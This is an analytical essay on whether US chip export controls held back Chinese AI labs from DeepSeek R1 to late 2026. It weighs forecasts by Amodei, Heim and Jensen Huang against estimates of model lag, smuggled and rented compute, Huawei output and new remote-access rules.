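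The lag argument also limits what defenders of the controls can claim. If the controls had barely begun to take effect, early 2025 was too soon to find much evidence of success, just as it was too soon for R1 to show that they had failed. Allen and Amodei still cite several facts from that time as signs that the policy was working.

### Signs that the controls were already working

The best of these is a remark Liang made in July 2024, when an interviewer asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation. He was talking to a Chinese outlet six months before R1 made his company famous, so he was probably not lobbying Washington. The remark is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted chips it could not get. It also means the controls were already having some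 effect nine months after the H800 ban. This fits a mild form of the lag argument, in which DeepSeek had enough chips for one very good model but could not grow as fast as it wished. The remark does not show how many more chips Liang would have bought or what he would have done with them.

By 2026 Liang apparently saw money as part of the problem. In the unconfirmed minutes, he attributes all of China's disadvantages in AI to a shortage of computing power, caused both by limits on buying advanced chips and by Chinese companies investing less.

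The full interview confirms that Liang was talking about methods and data when he mentioned needing up to four times the computing power. He had just said that the design of Llama, which many Chinese companies copied, was two generations behind the best foreign work, and he was explaining the gap. The Chinese original in 暗涌 has the same meaning. Allen misread the remark as describing the H800 penalty, and Heim and Huang misread it as an admission that DeepSeek had a quarter of the compute it needed to compete. Heim and Huang also place the quotation directly before the one about the embargo, although the two remarks answered different questions. A lab with inefficient methods needs more chips for each model, so a chip shortage would hurt it more, but the remark does not measure the effect of the controls.

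The outages are weaker evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek than Liang's complaint about chip bans. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The service failed repeatedly, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it far more likely that the company had too few chips to serve everyone. That is plausible, but the controls may not have caused the shortage. OpenAI, which could buy any chip it wanted, also had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model because it did not have enough GPUs. The H20 was legal to sell to China at the time, and IFP rates it as 20% faster than the H100 at inference, the task DeepSeek was struggling with. Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months, according to SemiAnalysis.

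DeepSeek may not have prepared for a surge of users. In the transcript on Gelonghui, Liang says the surge was never part of the plan and that the company chose not to compete for those users. He was speaking more than a year later and had reason to make a shortage sound like a choice. Even so, the outages mostly show that a small research company suddenly became popular.

Amodei argues from the mix of chips that DeepSeek would have had only H100s if the controls had no effect. SemiAnalysis's numbers offer some support for this, since buying H20s left DeepSeek with about half the training power that 50,000 H100s would have given it. But by the same numbers, banned H100s appear to have supplied about 40% of the power it did have, which is a large leak. Amodei also writes that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American AI companies. If so, the controls had changed which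 chips DeepSeek bought but had not yet held it back very much.

### What would refute the lag argument

Defenders of the controls have made predictions that give a rough deadline for judging them. Without one, defenders could attribute every good Chinese model to old chips or the latest loophole. Heim and Huang expect the controls to have a significant effect once leading models take 100,000 chips to train. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. He thought the most advanced AI would need millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027.

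The lag argument would fail if, with the controls still in force, Chinese labs had as many chips as American ones by then, including those they had smuggled, rented or bought from Chinese makers. It would also fail if they had far fewer chips but were no further behind than in January 2025 in the quality of their models and the number of people they could serve, because the shortage the controls created would not have mattered. One more impressive model would not refute the argument, because Heim and Huang never claimed that the controls could stop a single training run. It would not be refuted either if China caught up after Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell it better chips.

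## What happened to Chinese AI between R1 and December 2026

In the first months after R1, people on both sides of the dispute made predictions about Chinese models and chips. By December 2026, enough evidence existed to judge most of these predictions.

### The forecasts

Amodei made four predictions in January 2025. He thought R1 had appeared at a temporary "crossover point". Training models to reason was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could do it well. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He also argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. He thought smuggling would not fill the gap, because traders can hide $1 billion of business but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. He also wrote that China's own chips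 would not compete with American ones "any time soon".

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would probably catch up that year, while the United States would keep roughly ten times as much compute. He again argued that a chip shortage holds back a whole industry more than it holds back any single model.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted that the controls would build up Chinese chipmakers. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) describe him in *Jensen Huang is back* as once among Washington's most vocal advocates of selling chips to China.

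### How far behind the models were

Clark told Congress in June 2025 that Anthropic had tested R1 and an update that DeepSeek released in May. He estimated that each was about six months behind the American frontier when it was released. In one test, a model had to write code to make another AI model train faster. The original R1 achieved a median speed-up of 0.4% and the update 8.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic released in October 2024, achieved 26.25%, Claude Opus 4 achieved 200%, and an experienced engineer achieved 400%.

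The updated R1 did worse on this task than a model seven months older, so it was more than six months behind. It did better in hacking exercises, and it beat Anthropic's newest models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. Anthropic chose the tests and was comparing a competitor with its own products. It also kept the tests private, which prevents developers from training for them but means outsiders can't check the results.

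By mid-2026 another company, Moonshot AI, had overtaken DeepSeek. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. K3 is probably the most capable Chinese model, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). British and American government testers report on its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one benchmark, they gave each model a software flaw and measured whether it could build a complete attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

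Moonshot closed much of that gap within months. The Next Web reported in October that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor. If the two tests are comparable, K3.1 Pro was about as good in October as the top American models had been in July.

| Date | Chinese models' estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January and May 2025 | About 6 months | Anthropic's tests of both R1 versions, from Clark |
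| September 2026 | 4 months | Mozilla's estimate for models with downloadable weights |
| December 2026 | About 3 months | Time K3.1 Pro took to reach the level of one American model |
| Forecast, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Expected effect of new US restrictions |

The September figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the December one from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. The nine-month forecast comes from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Parekh, in *AI* (2026), also expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine.

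In late 2026, the best public Chinese models were an estimated three to six months behind the best US ones, and further behind on some tasks. R1 had been four to six months behind, so the lag did not clearly grow in almost two years.

### How much compute China had

Chinese companies were much further behind in chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the computers could use, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled each building.

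Horinger has as much computing power as an estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is estimated to equal 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s. xAI's Colossus 2 data center alone has the equivalent of about 1.1 million.

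China was much closer to the United States in buildings and power than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. This suggests that a shortage of chips held China back more than electricity or construction did.

Huawei's chips were only part of China's supply. Chinese companies also rented remote access to American chips in data centres abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, the rules had required a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, quoted by Kok and colleagues, estimates that foreign data centres supplied about 30% of Chinese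 companies' AI compute. The Institute for Progress projected that these data centres would provide the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 and, without new rules, 2.8 million a year later. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s in total at the end of 2026.

Smuggling had also grown far beyond the tens of thousands of chips that Heim gave as the highest estimates in May 2025. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. It doesn't give a number of chips, but an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. If they were all newer Blackwell chips using 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, equal to about 1.9 million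 H100s, because each Blackwell does the work of about 2.5 H100s.

The public evidence for this estimate comes from customs records. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. When a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia, but China counts it as an import from Taiwan. China's figures show 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Many of these are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in these records at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The records are good evidence of a large trade, but they account for less than a third of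 the 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, which sells the fuller data, attributes the rest to routes the records miss.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | About 1 million | Projection for the end of 2026 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.1–1.9 million | 1.5 gigawatts, at 1.4 or 2 kilowatts a chip |
| Huawei 910C | About 0.7 million | Estimated sales to March 2026 |

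These figures were calculated at different dates and with different methods, and they leave out older chips such as the H800 and H20. Even so, they suggest that Chinese AI still ran mostly on American chips, many of which the controls were meant to keep out of China.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026 and said it was short of compute. According to the unconfirmed minutes of Liang's investor meeting, it launched V4 with the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s.

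DeepSeek began to run V4 on Huawei chips. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for a later version, V4.1 Flash. Handling live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to new chips than a large training run. Having a Chinese supplier did not end the shortage. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, because China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity.

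It is also still disputed whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If it did, V4 is evidence of poor enforcement but isn't much evidence of how well a lab can do without the best American chips. If it didn't, V4 is better evidence that a company can stay competitive with few of them.

### Changes in the rules

Washington tightened and loosened the controls several times after R1. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. In January 2026 it loosened the controls further, this time on the H200, which has the processing power of an H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review.

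This time Beijing held up the imports. It urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. Those chips would have provided more than seven times Horinger's capacity. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had some US licences. At least part of China's chip shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from its own government's decisions.

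On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved against remote access. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, a Blackwell model.
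- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.
- Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

The limit is low. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together had nearly three times as much processing power as a data centre may now offer Chinese customers without a licence.

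Chinese companies quickly warned of delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year, and insiders thought the new rules could delay it until 2027. KIberblick also reports that the gap between Moonshot's top models could grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all foreign compute. Nvidia chips abroad had reportedly been crucial to developing its Kimi K3 model.

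These reports suggest that remote access had been helping Chinese labs keep up. But most of them are predictions, and companies have reason to blame Washington when a product is late. Existing data centres had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule could not have had its full effect by December.

### Distillation

Chinese labs also learned from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, people and data from what they owe to the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may have contributed a lot and American companies could do something about it.

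Distillation makes the small gap between the models harder to interpret. A lab can use it to save compute, but only if someone else has already trained a stronger model. Chinese labs might therefore stay a few months behind with far fewer chips and still be unable to take the lead. American labs began a crackdown on distillation in November 2026, just as Washington moved against rented and smuggled chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed.

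### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: few companies will keep up in reasoning models | Several Chinese labs were still releasing strong models | Wrong so far |
| Amodei: well-enforced controls can deny China millions of chips | About 3.3 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips | Not properly tested |
| Amodei: smuggling on a $10 billion scale is hard to hide | At least $11 billion visible in 2026 customs data | Right about hiding it, wrong about stopping it |
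| Amodei: Chinese chips will not compete soon | Huawei about four years behind Nvidia | Right |
| Heim: Chinese models will match American ones in 2025 | Still three to six months behind in late 2026 | Close, but too early |
| Heim: the US will keep a large lead in compute | Huge gaps in chip output and in the largest sites | Right, though the tenfold ratio is unconfirmed |
| Huang: controls will build up Chinese chipmakers | Strong demand, but limited output | Partly right |

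Amodei's forecast about millions of chips is the hardest to judge. China did get the equivalent of millions of H100s, but he had said that only well-enforced controls would prevent this. Enforcement was poor, and the rules didn't cover rented chips for most of the period. The outcome therefore doesn't disprove his claim about what strict controls could do, but his argument that loopholes were closing fast enough looks weaker, because Washington took almost two years after R1 to restrict remote access. He was right that $11 billion of trade would leave traces, but the chips still reached China.

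Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, each roughly seven times as powerful as Huawei's. On these estimates, Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute. This ratio overstates the gap between the US and China, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, largely because US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

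Huang was right that the controls would give Chinese chipmakers eager customers. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Wang, and its absence would leave a gap that Chinese suppliers could not quickly fill. But Huawei's sales are a poor measure of how much Chinese manufacturing has improved. Heim estimates that TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, through a front company and in breach of the controls. Each 910B chip uses one of these dies and each 910C uses two, so the chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 needed about 2.4 million. Some of those dies came from SMIC, but Huawei could have built nearly all of its early supply from TSMC's. SMIC's output after the TSMC dies run out will be a better test of Huang's forecast.
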